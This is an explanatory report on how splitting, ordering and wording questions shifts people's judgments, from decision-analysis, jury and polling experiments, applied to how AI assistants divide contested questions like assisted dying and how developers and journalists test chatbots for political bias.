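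In later tests, reported in 2001, Mari Pöyhönen, Hans Vrolijk and Raimo Hämäläinen found that dividing an item could lower its weight as well as raise it, and that part of the change came from the procedure. People often assign points only to rank the items and don't adjust the numbers when the list gets longer. Converting those points into shares of 100% then gives extra weight to a topic that has been divided into more items. For example, someone might give 100 points to patients' choice and 80 to the risk of abuse. If abuse is divided into three items and the person gives each of them 80 points, choice gets only 100 of the 340 points, or about 29%, though the person may still consider it the most important item.

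Benjamin Hobbs and a colleague proposed a correction in 2007. They treated each stated weight as a mixture of the person's real weight and an equal share of the total. In simplified form, with *n* items on the list,

stated weight = λ × real weight + (1 − λ) / n,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose someone really gives choice and abuse half the weight each, abuse is split into three items, and λ is 0.5. Choice then gets a stated weight of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 / 4, or 37.5%, and abuse gets the other 62.5%. An analyst who knew λ could work backwards to the real weights. Estimating it requires asking people about more than one division of the same question, which a decision analyst can do over an afternoon and an assistant usually can't.

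Grouping can influence choices even when nobody assigns explicit weights. Ding and Feldman describe research by Feng and colleagues in which people selected job applicants grouped by the researchers according to gender, nationality or university. People chose applicants who varied more in whichever characteristic was used to group them, and so did experienced personnel managers. However, attempts to repeat a well-known experiment in which people picked sweets from several bowls have had mixed results.

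### When dividing a problem helps

Good evidence also supports dividing questions. Suppose someone wants to know how many assisted deaths a country of 60 million people would have each year under a new law. A direct guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It is easier to estimate that about 1% of the population, or 600,000 people, dies each year, and that perhaps 2% of those deaths would be assisted, which gives 12,000.

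Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong studied this method in 1994. They first reanalysed two earlier studies and found that dividing the problem had improved accuracy on nine questions where the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but had not helped on six others. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Dividing the problem again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made other estimates less accurate. If someone already has a fair idea of the total, multiplying several rough guesses only adds errors.

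These experiments support dividing the factual side of a question into parts. An assistant that estimates the number of assisted deaths step by step will probably give a more accurate figure than a user's guess. The experiments give no evidence about dividing value judgments, which nobody can check against a true answer.

In a 2019 article, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol, a method for decisions that involve an overall judgment, such as whether to buy a company. Managers choose a handful of key assessments in advance, make each one separately on the evidence, and put off any overall verdict until they have finished. This is meant to stop an early impression from influencing everything that follows. Managers still make the final judgment intuitively, with the assessments in front of them.

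Kahneman had designed something similar for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and these impressions barely predicted how the recruits would do. Kahneman made the interviewers score six traits one at a time, using factual questions, and the scores predicted performance much better. The interviewers disliked being reduced to scoring, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating. That rating was as accurate as the six scores combined.

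The best evidence for dividing a question into parts comes from research on hiring. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of studies and estimated that structured interviews correlate with later job performance at 0.42, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews also give every candidate the same questions, so separate scoring may not explain the whole difference. Hiring also differs from many contested questions because a manager can check a year later whether the new employee performed well.

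The most important feature of the protocol is that the people deciding agree on the list of assessments before they see the evidence, so nobody can pick assessments to suit a conclusion. When an AI assistant divides a question, the user sees the list and the findings together, without having agreed to either.

### Juries

The questions juries decide resemble contested questions because they often combine facts with a judgment about what is reasonable or fair. In a general verdict, the jury says only who wins. In a special verdict, it answers a list of factual questions, such as whether a statement was false, and the judge applies the law to its answers.

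American courts have worried that such lists influence the outcome. In 1968 a jury convicted the paediatrician Benjamin Spock of conspiring to help young men resist the draft. The trial judge had asked the jurors ten specific questions as well as whether Spock was guilty. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1969, partly because of those questions, and wrote that there was "no easier way to reach, and perhaps force, a verdict of guilty" than to go step by step. The court thought a juror who had answered yes to each small question would find it hard to say no at the end, even if the juror's conscience objected.

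Experiments give the court's worry only partial support. Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler compared general and special verdicts in a mock defamation trial in 1990 and found little difference in which side jurors favoured. This was a civil case, where jurors may have had less reason to object on grounds of conscience than in the trial of a war protester.

Splitting the trial itself seems to matter more. In a split trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is liable before it hears the evidence on damages. Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens, also in 1990, had mock juries hear a case about injuries from toxic chemicals, either all at once or in separate stages. Juries in the split trials were less likely to find for the injured people, but awarded them more money when they did. In 1963 Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan had likewise found that defendants in real injury cases in Chicago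 won more often when judges split the trial, though the cases were not randomly assigned to be split.

Much of this effect probably comes from withholding information. A jury that decides on liability first has not yet heard how badly the victims suffered. The law says suffering should not influence a finding of liability, so by that standard the split makes the decision fairer. No such rule applies to assisted dying, and suffering is one of the main reasons people support it. An answer that covered safeguards first and left suffering for a later message could have much the same effect as a split trial. Covering both in the same answer would avoid the problem.

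### Reading someone else's division

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the parts and the participants supplied the numbers. An assistant does both, then leaves the user to decide how much each part matters. This should weaken some of the effects. If an assistant reports that inspectors found missing paperwork in 2% of cases, the user doesn't have to guess the figure and so can't skew it towards 50% or an equal share. The user still has to guess if the assistant lists possible abuses without saying how common they are.

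Redelmeier and colleagues ran one experiment in which people only read a list. They described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The rest read the same sentence with four more serious conditions added, such as bleeding around the brain. Of those who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list. The difference is only about nine students, and some may reasonably have taken the longer list as a hint that the added conditions mattered. But users may read an assistant's answer the same way.

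People think a risk less likely when they read a separate probability for each of its causes. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found this in 13 experiments and called it the unlikelihood effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves repeated one of the experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024). All participants read that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read that one kind of flea infects 8% of people, another 10%, and so on through seven kinds. They judged infection less likely than those who read only the total.

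Most people in that group still gave answers close to 58%, but a minority gave very low answers, which accounted for much of the difference. Some of that minority had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. People who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect.

Ingendahl and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake in experiments with nearly 1,200 people. Without help, the two groups differed by 0.70 standard deviations. Adding a pie chart cut the difference to 0.23, and it disappeared when people first solved a similar addition problem. The remedies were less effective elsewhere. When the researchers split a 96% risk into 21 small ones and never stated the total, the difference was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and still 0.87 with one.

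An assistant could easily cause the same mistake. Suppose it says that paperwork was missing in 2% of cases, reports were late in 3% and there was no second opinion in 1%. Some readers will conclude that about 2% of cases go wrong, but the figure is 6% if no case had more than one fault. It could be as low as 3% if the faults occurred in the same cases, so the assistant needs to give the overall rate.

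Neglect of omissions should carry over most fully to users of AI assistants, because the people who overlooked missing branches were also working from a division that someone else had made. Splitting bias could carry over too, since users still decide how much each part matters. However, most users never write weights down, so the part of the bias that comes from handing out points would disappear. Three paragraphs on abuse might still feel weightier than one on choice, but the experiments on numerical weights did not test this.

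When an AI assistant divides a question, users get the more accurate estimates without doing the work themselves, but they probably get less protection against first impressions. That protection depends on judging each part separately before forming an overall view, and someone reading about assisted dying may have formed one by the end of the first paragraph.

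## What polls show about wording, order and lead-in questions

Since the 1940s, pollsters have tested how wording and order affect people's answers to political and moral questions. They randomly split a sample in two, give each half a different version of the questionnaire and compare the answers. Many of these experiments measured people's conclusions, such as whether a practice should be legal, whereas most experiments on unpacking and splitting measured only estimates or weights.

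The early items in a questionnaire, like the parts of a divided answer, bring considerations to mind before people reach the main question. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, explain that a person interprets the question, retrieves some relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment and picks a response. People rarely retrieve everything they believe about an issue. They retrieve something like a sample, which is more likely to include whatever an earlier question just raised.

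Polls are an imperfect comparison because respondents have to answer each item, while an assistant's user only reads. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, suspects that stating an opinion affects later answers more than merely thinking about the topic, so polls may overstate the influence of an answer divided into parts. But a poll item usually contains no evidence, and an assistant's paragraph on safeguards may contain a good deal, so the divided answer could move people further.

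### One question before another

In 1979 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion when there was a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% did. About 300 people answered each version. Nearly the same share said yes to the question about birth defects in either position, 84% and 83%.

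Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 14 samples from 12 countries. Support for the woman who wanted no more children clearly fell in 12 of the 14 samples. It fell from 76.8% to 64.1% in the United Kingdom and by about 21 percentage points in two German samples. In Japan the order made no difference.

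Nobody has fully explained this effect. One theory is that people who have just considered birth defects subtract them from the reasons the married woman might have. But when another team asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, none mentioned birth defects. Smith adds that support also fell among people who opposed abortion even for birth defects, and they had nothing to subtract. Another theory is that not wanting more children seems a weaker reason in contrast to a very strong one. Yet in Denmark and Norway, people accepted the two reasons about equally often when each question came first, and support for the married woman still fell by about 10 points.

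In a better understood example from 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home. That rose to 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that the first question reminds people that it is fair to treat both countries' reporters the same way. Schuman and Presser found a much smaller effect in 1980.

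The norm can also reduce openness. Among people who would refuse Communist reporters, Smith found that about 40% wanted American reporters admitted to Communist countries if that question came first, but only about 22% did if it came after the question about Communist reporters. These groups were small, with 40 and 74 people.

Some of these changes in people's answers seem to reflect learning rather than distortion. Someone who notices that they are demanding a right they would deny to others has learned something about their own opinion, and Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that such changes can last. A subquestion about whether patients may refuse a ventilator might similarly help a user understand their own opinion on assisted dying.

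### Four patterns

In 2002, David Moore of the polling company Gallup sorted order effects into four patterns, each with an example from a national poll. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports the results for people who gave a definite answer.

| Pattern | Question | When asked first | When asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (September 1997) | Is Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy? | 53% | 59% |
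| | Is Al Gore? | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast (March 1995) | Is Newt Gingrich honest and trustworthy? | 48% | 41% |
| | Is Bob Dole? | 69% | 71% |
| Additive (June 1996) | Do many or almost all white people dislike black people? | 42% | 54% |
| | Do many or almost all black people dislike white people? | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive (July 1999) | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66% | 54% |
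| | Should Shoeless Joe Jackson? | 48% | 36% |

People judged Clinton and Gore, the president and vice-president, more alike once they had thought about both. Gingrich and Dole also belonged to the same party, but people judged them less alike after thinking about both. So a pollster who knows that two questions are related can't predict from that alone which way the second answer will move. Similarly, a paragraph on palliative care could make assisted dying look like one more form of care for the dying, or like a poor substitute for palliative care.

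The baseball example isolates the effect of order less well than the others. Because many people had forgotten the two players' offences, the interviewer explained before each question that Rose faced charges of gambling on games, or that Jackson faced charges of taking money to lose the 1919 World Series. By the second question, people had therefore heard about both scandals, and the extra information may have lowered support as much as the order did.

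Wang and Busemeyer, who use the mathematics of quantum theory only as a model of judgment, predicted that the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other will be the same in both orders. That share was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other for Clinton and Gore, but 34% and 19% for the baseball players. The prediction assumes that people are given nothing but the first question before they answer the second, and the background information about the players broke that assumption. An assistant also breaks it by adding information to every part, so even a well-tested regularity about polls may not hold for its users.

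### Parts before the whole

Many polls ask about part of something and then about all of it, as an assistant does when it covers four aspects of a law before returning to the law as a whole. In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz published a study that asked American students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. When the question about life came first, the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. When the question about dating came first, the correlation was 0.66, perhaps because students were then judging their lives as a whole by their dating.

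In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and a colleague reported that asking people about their relationships before asking about their life satisfaction raised the correlation between the two answers from 0.32 to 0.67. But *Many Labs 2*, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories reran well-known experiments, repeated the study with more than 7,000 people and found the correlation slightly lower when the relationship question came first.

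National surveys also conflict on the effect of question order. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American public opinion, 56% of very happily married people called themselves very happy overall when the question about marriage came just before, and 48% did when it came after. A similar experiment by Schuman and Presser found the opposite. Political examples may be more reliable. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

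Asking about the parts of a subject first can also change how much interest people express in it. In *Effects of Question Order on Survey Responses*, McFarland (1981) found that Kentucky survey respondents expressed more interest in politics and religion after a series of specific questions on those topics than before it.

### Wording

In American surveys from the mid-1980s, 23% of people said the government was spending too little on "welfare", while 64% said it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". Kenneth Rasinski analysed these experiments in 1989 and found consistent wording effects over three years. Pollsters meant the two phrases to describe the same policy, as in equivalence framing, but the phrases are not quite logically equal because "welfare" may call to mind particular programmes, or people who could work.

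Answers about assisted dying vary just as much with wording. In an Australian study, 79% of patients supported "the idea of euthanasia" and 70% thought a doctor should be able to "assist a patient to die". Only 34% of the same patients thought a doctor should be able to "deliberately bring about a patient's death".

Magelssen, Supphellen and colleagues (2016), in *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, ran a randomised test of two questionnaires on 3,050 Norwegians in June 2015. One defined euthanasia as a doctor intentionally killing a person who asks for it, then asked in general terms whether the law should allow various practices. The other called assisted dying "self-determined ending of life" and described a patient in great pain and a doctor acting after careful consideration. People answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly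 agree).

The descriptive version raised average support for assisted suicide in terminal illness from 3.78 to 4.11. For patients with an incurable disease who were not dying, it raised support from 2.84 to 3.67, which moved the average Norwegian in the sample from slightly against to moderately in favour.

Some of this is emphasis framing, because the descriptive question about incurable disease mentioned suffering that nobody could sufficiently relieve and the plain question did not. Magelssen and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people already picture a suffering patient when they hear about assisted dying. Their argument is more convincing for terminal illness, where the difference was small, than for chronic disease, where people might picture anything from constant agony to well-controlled diabetes.

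### Stressing one consideration

The best-known experiment on emphasis framing dates from 1997, when Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students in Ohio one of two television news reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies and make speeches.

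Nelson and his colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why. Students thought of ideas such as free speech and public order equally quickly whichever version they had read, but the version affected how important they considered each idea. This suggests that emphasis can influence people without making any idea come to mind more easily. An assistant might mention both a patient's choice and the risk of abuse, and still influence users by treating one of them as the central issue.

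Competing arguments weaken these effects. In a 2004 study by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, 85% of people said they would allow a hate group's rally when the question first mentioned the importance of free speech, and 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence. When people heard both considerations, their answers matched their general political outlook more closely than when they heard only one. In 2007 Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing arguments of similar strength largely cancelled out, leaving opinions close to those of people who had read neither. But a strong argument swayed people more than a weak one, even when the weak one appeared more often.

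An assistant therefore cannot balance an answer just by giving each side the same number of subquestions, because one side's subquestions may be much more persuasive.

### Two chains of questions, one conclusion

In an episode of the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, the civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby shows a colleague how to get opposite poll results on national service, Britain's compulsory military service, which ended in the 1960s. He asks one set of leading questions about crime and discipline and another about war and weapons. By the end of each set, the colleague agrees with the conclusion Sir Humphrey wants.

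Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* describes the company's poll of 2,158 British adults on 2–4 February 2024, in which half were asked one series of questions and half the other. The detailed results are in Ipsos' *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024).

| Chain leading towards national service | Yes | Chain leading away from it | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about young people without jobs? | 52% | Worried about the danger of war? | 63% |
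| Worried about rising teenage crime? | 81% | Worried about the growth of armaments? | 73% |
| A lack of discipline in comprehensive schools? | 72% | A danger in giving young people guns and teaching them to kill? | 79% |
| Would young people welcome authority and leadership? | 59% | Wrong to force people to take up arms? | 79% |
| In favour of reintroducing national service? | 45% | Opposed to reintroducing it? | 48% |

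Supporters outnumbered opponents by 45% to 38% after the first chain of questions, but opponents led by 48% to 34% after the second. None of the lead-in questions is false or irrelevant, and an assistant could turn most of them into subquestions with honest answers.

The test does not show that the chains caused the difference, because the last question changed too. People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which 59.6% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. When the statement blamed social conditions instead, only 43.2% disagreed. Reversing the statement produced this 16-point gap without any lead-in questions. In the Ipsos poll, support for national service differed by 11 points, so the reversal alone could have produced the whole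 difference.

The answers by age suggest that the shift was limited, whatever caused it. People aged 55 to 75 favoured national service after either chain of questions, by 54% to 33% and by 48% to 36%. People aged 18 to 34 opposed it after either chain. Only the group aged 35 to 54 changed sides, favouring it by 42% to 39% after one chain and opposing it by 52% to 32% after the other.

A 1987 Chicago survey is better evidence because its main question stayed the same. Researchers asked whether the government should spend more on welfare. Before that question, they gave some people items about the government's responsibility for people, and others items about economic individualism, the idea that people should get ahead by their own efforts. Among those who mostly agreed with the responsibility items, 78% favoured more spending if those items came first, and 53% did if the individualism items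 came first. Among those who mostly disagreed with the responsibility items, the figures were 52% and 42%.

The same survey included a question about American aid to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Support was 9 to 19 points higher after questions about Cuba than after questions about Vietnam. The earlier questions gave people a different comparison to think about, but no new information about Nicaragua.

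Smith concludes from these results that lead-in questions have the most effect on people who agree with them, although the researchers who ran the survey reported no such pattern. If Smith is right, a paragraph on abuse would most influence users who already found abuse plausible.

The Norwegian study included a lead-in series on assisted dying itself. Half the participants first answered five items, including whether legalisation might put pressure on weak groups and whether society should expand palliative care instead. Support for assisted dying in incurable disease was nonetheless higher among people who answered these items first, averaging 3.47 compared with 3.03 among those who did not.

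Magelssen and colleagues attribute this to two other items in the series, about assisted dying for people with a mental illness and for people who are simply tired of life. Most participants rejected both, and may then have seen accepting the less extreme cases as a moderate position. The study cannot separate the effects of the five items, but it shows that listing opponents' concerns first does not necessarily help opponents. An assistant that began with the most controversial extensions of the law might make a narrow law look more reasonable.

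### Voting advice applications

Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, divide the question "Whom should I vote for?" into parts. They ask users to agree or disagree with a few dozen policy statements, then use a formula to combine the answers and show which parties match best. This goes further than an assistant that leaves the judgment to the user.

Designers of voting applications have a good deal of influence over the results through their choice of statements. In 2009 Stefaan Walgrave, Michiel Nuytemans and Koen Pepermans simulated 500,000 versions of a Belgian application, each with a different set of 36 statements. The parties' positions and the voters' opinions stayed the same, but the choice of statements considerably changed how often the application recommended each party. This supports the critics' argument about selection, and shows that the problem can persist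 even with 36 statements.

A different recommendation may not change how someone votes. In 2021 Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz combined the results of 22 studies from nine countries. Using a voting advice application was associated with changes in reported vote choice, but the evidence was much weaker in the few studies that used randomised experiments. People who seek out voting advice are probably more undecided beforehand, so comparing them with everyone else exaggerates the effect of the advice. Users can ignore a recommendation they find absurd, but they may find it harder to discount four paragraphs from an AI assistant that don't openly recommend anything.

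### When the effects are small

Order matters less often than textbook examples suggest. Smith reviewed two searches for unplanned order effects. Schuman and Presser checked 113 questions in a Detroit survey and judged that about three showed real effects. Smith checked 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey and found about six. These searches probably missed some effects, because both surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order. Kalton and Schuman report that experimenters have often found no effect even between closely related questions. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) found none when they asked 874 Germans about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

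Where pollsters have deliberately reversed two neighbouring questions, effects seem more common. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) analysed national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. According to Inside Science, a science news service, there were 70 surveys, 66 of them from the Pew Research Center. The project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes the order effects as "large and significant". But pollsters have most reason to vary the order of questions when they suspect it matters. Subquestions in a divided answer are also neighbours on a single topic, though, so the higher rate is probably the better guide to them.

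The effect of one poll question on another usually weakens as the distance between them grows. Smith found three cases in which earlier questions influenced only the first item of the series that followed. If the same is true of people reading an AI assistant's answer, the last subquestion in the answer is most likely to influence their conclusion.

People with firm views change their answers less. In one of Smith's examples, first asking people whether they felt powerless and ignored lowered their confidence in big companies. The drop was 23 points among people in the middle of a seven-level scale of alienation and about 6 points among the most alienated, while the least alienated became more confident. An average can therefore hide shifts in opposite directions. An assistant's answer might push some users towards supporting assisted dying and others away from it, while leaving overall support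 unchanged.

People who know an issue well are also less swayed by earlier questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal before Congress. After questions on inflation, 27.5% favoured it, compared with 12.5% after unrelated questions, apparently because people guessed that the bill was meant to fight inflation. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue. An assistant could therefore state what a proposed law would allow before discussing any part of it.

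Education seems to offer limited protection against wording and order effects. Stark and colleagues found that it made no difference to the order effects they studied, and Rasinski found that wording also influenced well-educated people and those with stable attitudes.

Balanced questions help, and even a brief mention of the other side may provide much of the benefit. Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*, compared items that stated both sides in full with items that stated one side and only briefly acknowledged the other. The answers were similar in two national experiments. A single sentence saying that some people think doctors must never kill, whatever the evidence on safeguards, might therefore correct much of the imbalance in a purely factual answer. But it might have less effect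 in a four-paragraph answer, since the poll questions were only a sentence or two long.

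## How assistants divide and frame contested questions in practice

No published study seems to have recorded which subquestions AI assistants choose when they divide a contested question. Developers and outside researchers have tested assistants for political bias in other ways, mostly by checking whether an answer takes a side, treats both sides alike or changes with the user's wording. A few of these tests might detect a slanted set of subquestions, but most would not.

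### The developers' own tests

In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, which run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five kinds of bias, which the company calls axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
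- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. These scores don't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

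Asymmetric coverage is the axis most relevant to dividing a question. An answer has this fault if it stresses one perspective or omits others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one. A grader using this definition could mark down the four-part answer on assisted dying for omitting the view that doctors must never kill. But the grader would have to identify the missing view unprompted, and an answer that mentions supporters and opponents in every paragraph can look complete. OpenAI developed the grading instructions using reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity. If those answers omitted the same view, the grader would be even less likely to detect the omission.

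Some of the prompts already divide the contested question into parts. In OpenAI's example of a neutral prompt on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in "security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests". A model that answers under those three headings is following the user, so its answer doesn't show which headings it would have chosen itself. OpenAI's neutral prompt on family values, "Are young moms happy?", is a factual subquestion of a much larger dispute.

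OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of the sampled responses probably had nothing to do with politics, so the figure is little help in judging answers to contested questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political viewpoints. A Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views.

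In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published with that model, Anthropic describes the model as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as broadly similar to its previous models on bias and integrity.

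### Equal answers built on the same slanted division

A pair of answers can score well on Anthropic's test even if both use the same slanted division of the question. Suppose Claude has to argue for legalising assisted dying in response to one prompt and against it in response to another. It builds both essays on the same four factual subquestions, about use, safeguards, pressure and palliative care. The essays are equally long, cite equally good studies and each concede one point to the other side.

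Neither essay mentions a patient's right to choose or a doctor's duty not to kill. If opponents rely mainly on that duty while supporters rely mainly on good results, these omissions remove the opponents' best argument but only a lesser one for supporters. The grader compares the two essays, so an omission they share tends not to affect the comparison.

A careful grader might still notice that one essay is less persuasive, but the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that this depends on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one side's answer was notably more persuasive or an answer said only that the issue was complex.

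As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. This is good evidence that the models apply the criteria consistently, but no evidence that the criteria cover everything, since two graders can agree because neither has noticed what is missing. Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures of political bias might give quite different results.

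Many of the tasks, such as writing persuasive essays and funny stories, also come from users who have already picked a side, not from users who want to know whether assisted dying should be legal. Someone who asks for an essay against legalisation probably knows at least one argument against it and will notice if it is missing, while an undecided user is less likely to notice.

### Direct questions and very short answers

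In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the chatbots had to answer in 30 words with personalisation off, and a reporter recorded whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The table gives the results that Mediaite and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported for five of the six. Arya is a chatbot from Gab, a right-wing social media platform.

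| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The sixth, xAI's Grok 4.3, gave only left-leaning arguments 40% of the time, though it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model.

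Claude's result does not necessarily conflict with the 95% that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored on Anthropic's test, because the two tests measure different things. A model may argue equally well for either side when asked to, yet mention only one side when it answers a direct question in 30 words. The direct question is closer to what an undecided user would ask, although few users set such a tight word limit.

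A thirty-word answer is too short to divide a question into parts, so the *Post*'s test can't show how assistants do this. It can still help show which considerations they select, because a model with space for only one or two has to prioritize. But the scoring recorded only the political side of each answer. An answer that weighed suffering against the risk of abuse would count as "both", and so would one that weighed the right to choose against the duty not to kill.

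An assistant that presents both sides more often is not always fairer. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) that developers' decisions can introduce biases beyond partisan politics. A habit of discussing consequences and leaving out principles could be one such bias. It would hurt different sides on different issues, so a count of left-leaning and right-leaning answers might not reveal it.

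### How the user's wording changes the answer

People rarely ask political questions in neutral words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how much a question's framing affects models' answers, using ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one part of the study, they changed only politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they changed the premise, so that a question about immigration mentioned either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. The models either chose an answer on a five-point scale or wrote freely, and three of the ten scored all the written answers on the same scale.

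The models moved towards the position the wording suggested. Swapping terms shifted their average stance by 0.74 points, and changing the premise shifted it by 1.14. Swapping terms alone made the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) switch sides in 16.9% of matched pairs. The three closed models switched in 4.2% of pairs.

Users mostly see written answers, where the effect of loaded terms was smaller. The open-weight models switched sides in 9.8% of written pairs and the closed ones in 1.2%. Premises had more influence on the closed models' written answers, shifting them by 0.70 to 1.79 points.

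Part of the premise effect may come from assistants simply responding to what the user asked, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. If someone asks about immigration and public services, a good answer will discuss public services. A slanted division could also arise this way without any bias in the model, since the user's premise becomes the first subquestion and the others follow from it. For example, a user who asks whether assisted dying should be legal "given how easily families can pressure the old" will probably read a good deal about family pressure.

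The study would detect this only if the final stance changed. Two answers could both score 3, the middle of the scale, even if one discussed only safeguards and the other only pain. The study also didn't test whether a model's opening affects the rest of its answer. An assistant generates each paragraph based on the text before it, so a first paragraph about pressure might influence the later ones much as a user's premise does.

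Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, studied how wording affects answers to factual questions. They tested nine open models on 54,756 questions, none of them political, built from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and doesn't know whom to name in the claim. The right category is "courts". In the researchers' illustration, the model says yes both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?"

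The medical questions are closer to emphasis framing. The patient's case stays the same, but the question draws attention to only some of the findings, which can make a wrong diagnosis look plausible.

Kim and colleagues found that a model could have high average accuracy and still answer almost no case correctly in all of its versions. This standard is severe because a case in the yes-or-no format has at least 54 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of them right in at most about 6% of cases. The tested models are also fairly small, with up to 70 billion parameters, and leading assistants may do better.

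Still, an assistant that divides a question has to word the factual subquestions itself. It might draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same inspection reports if it asks whether the safeguards fail than if it asks whether they work. A test like this one could expose that inconsistency, because the reports have a correct reading, but it could not show whether the assistant should have asked about safeguards at all.

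### Who is asking

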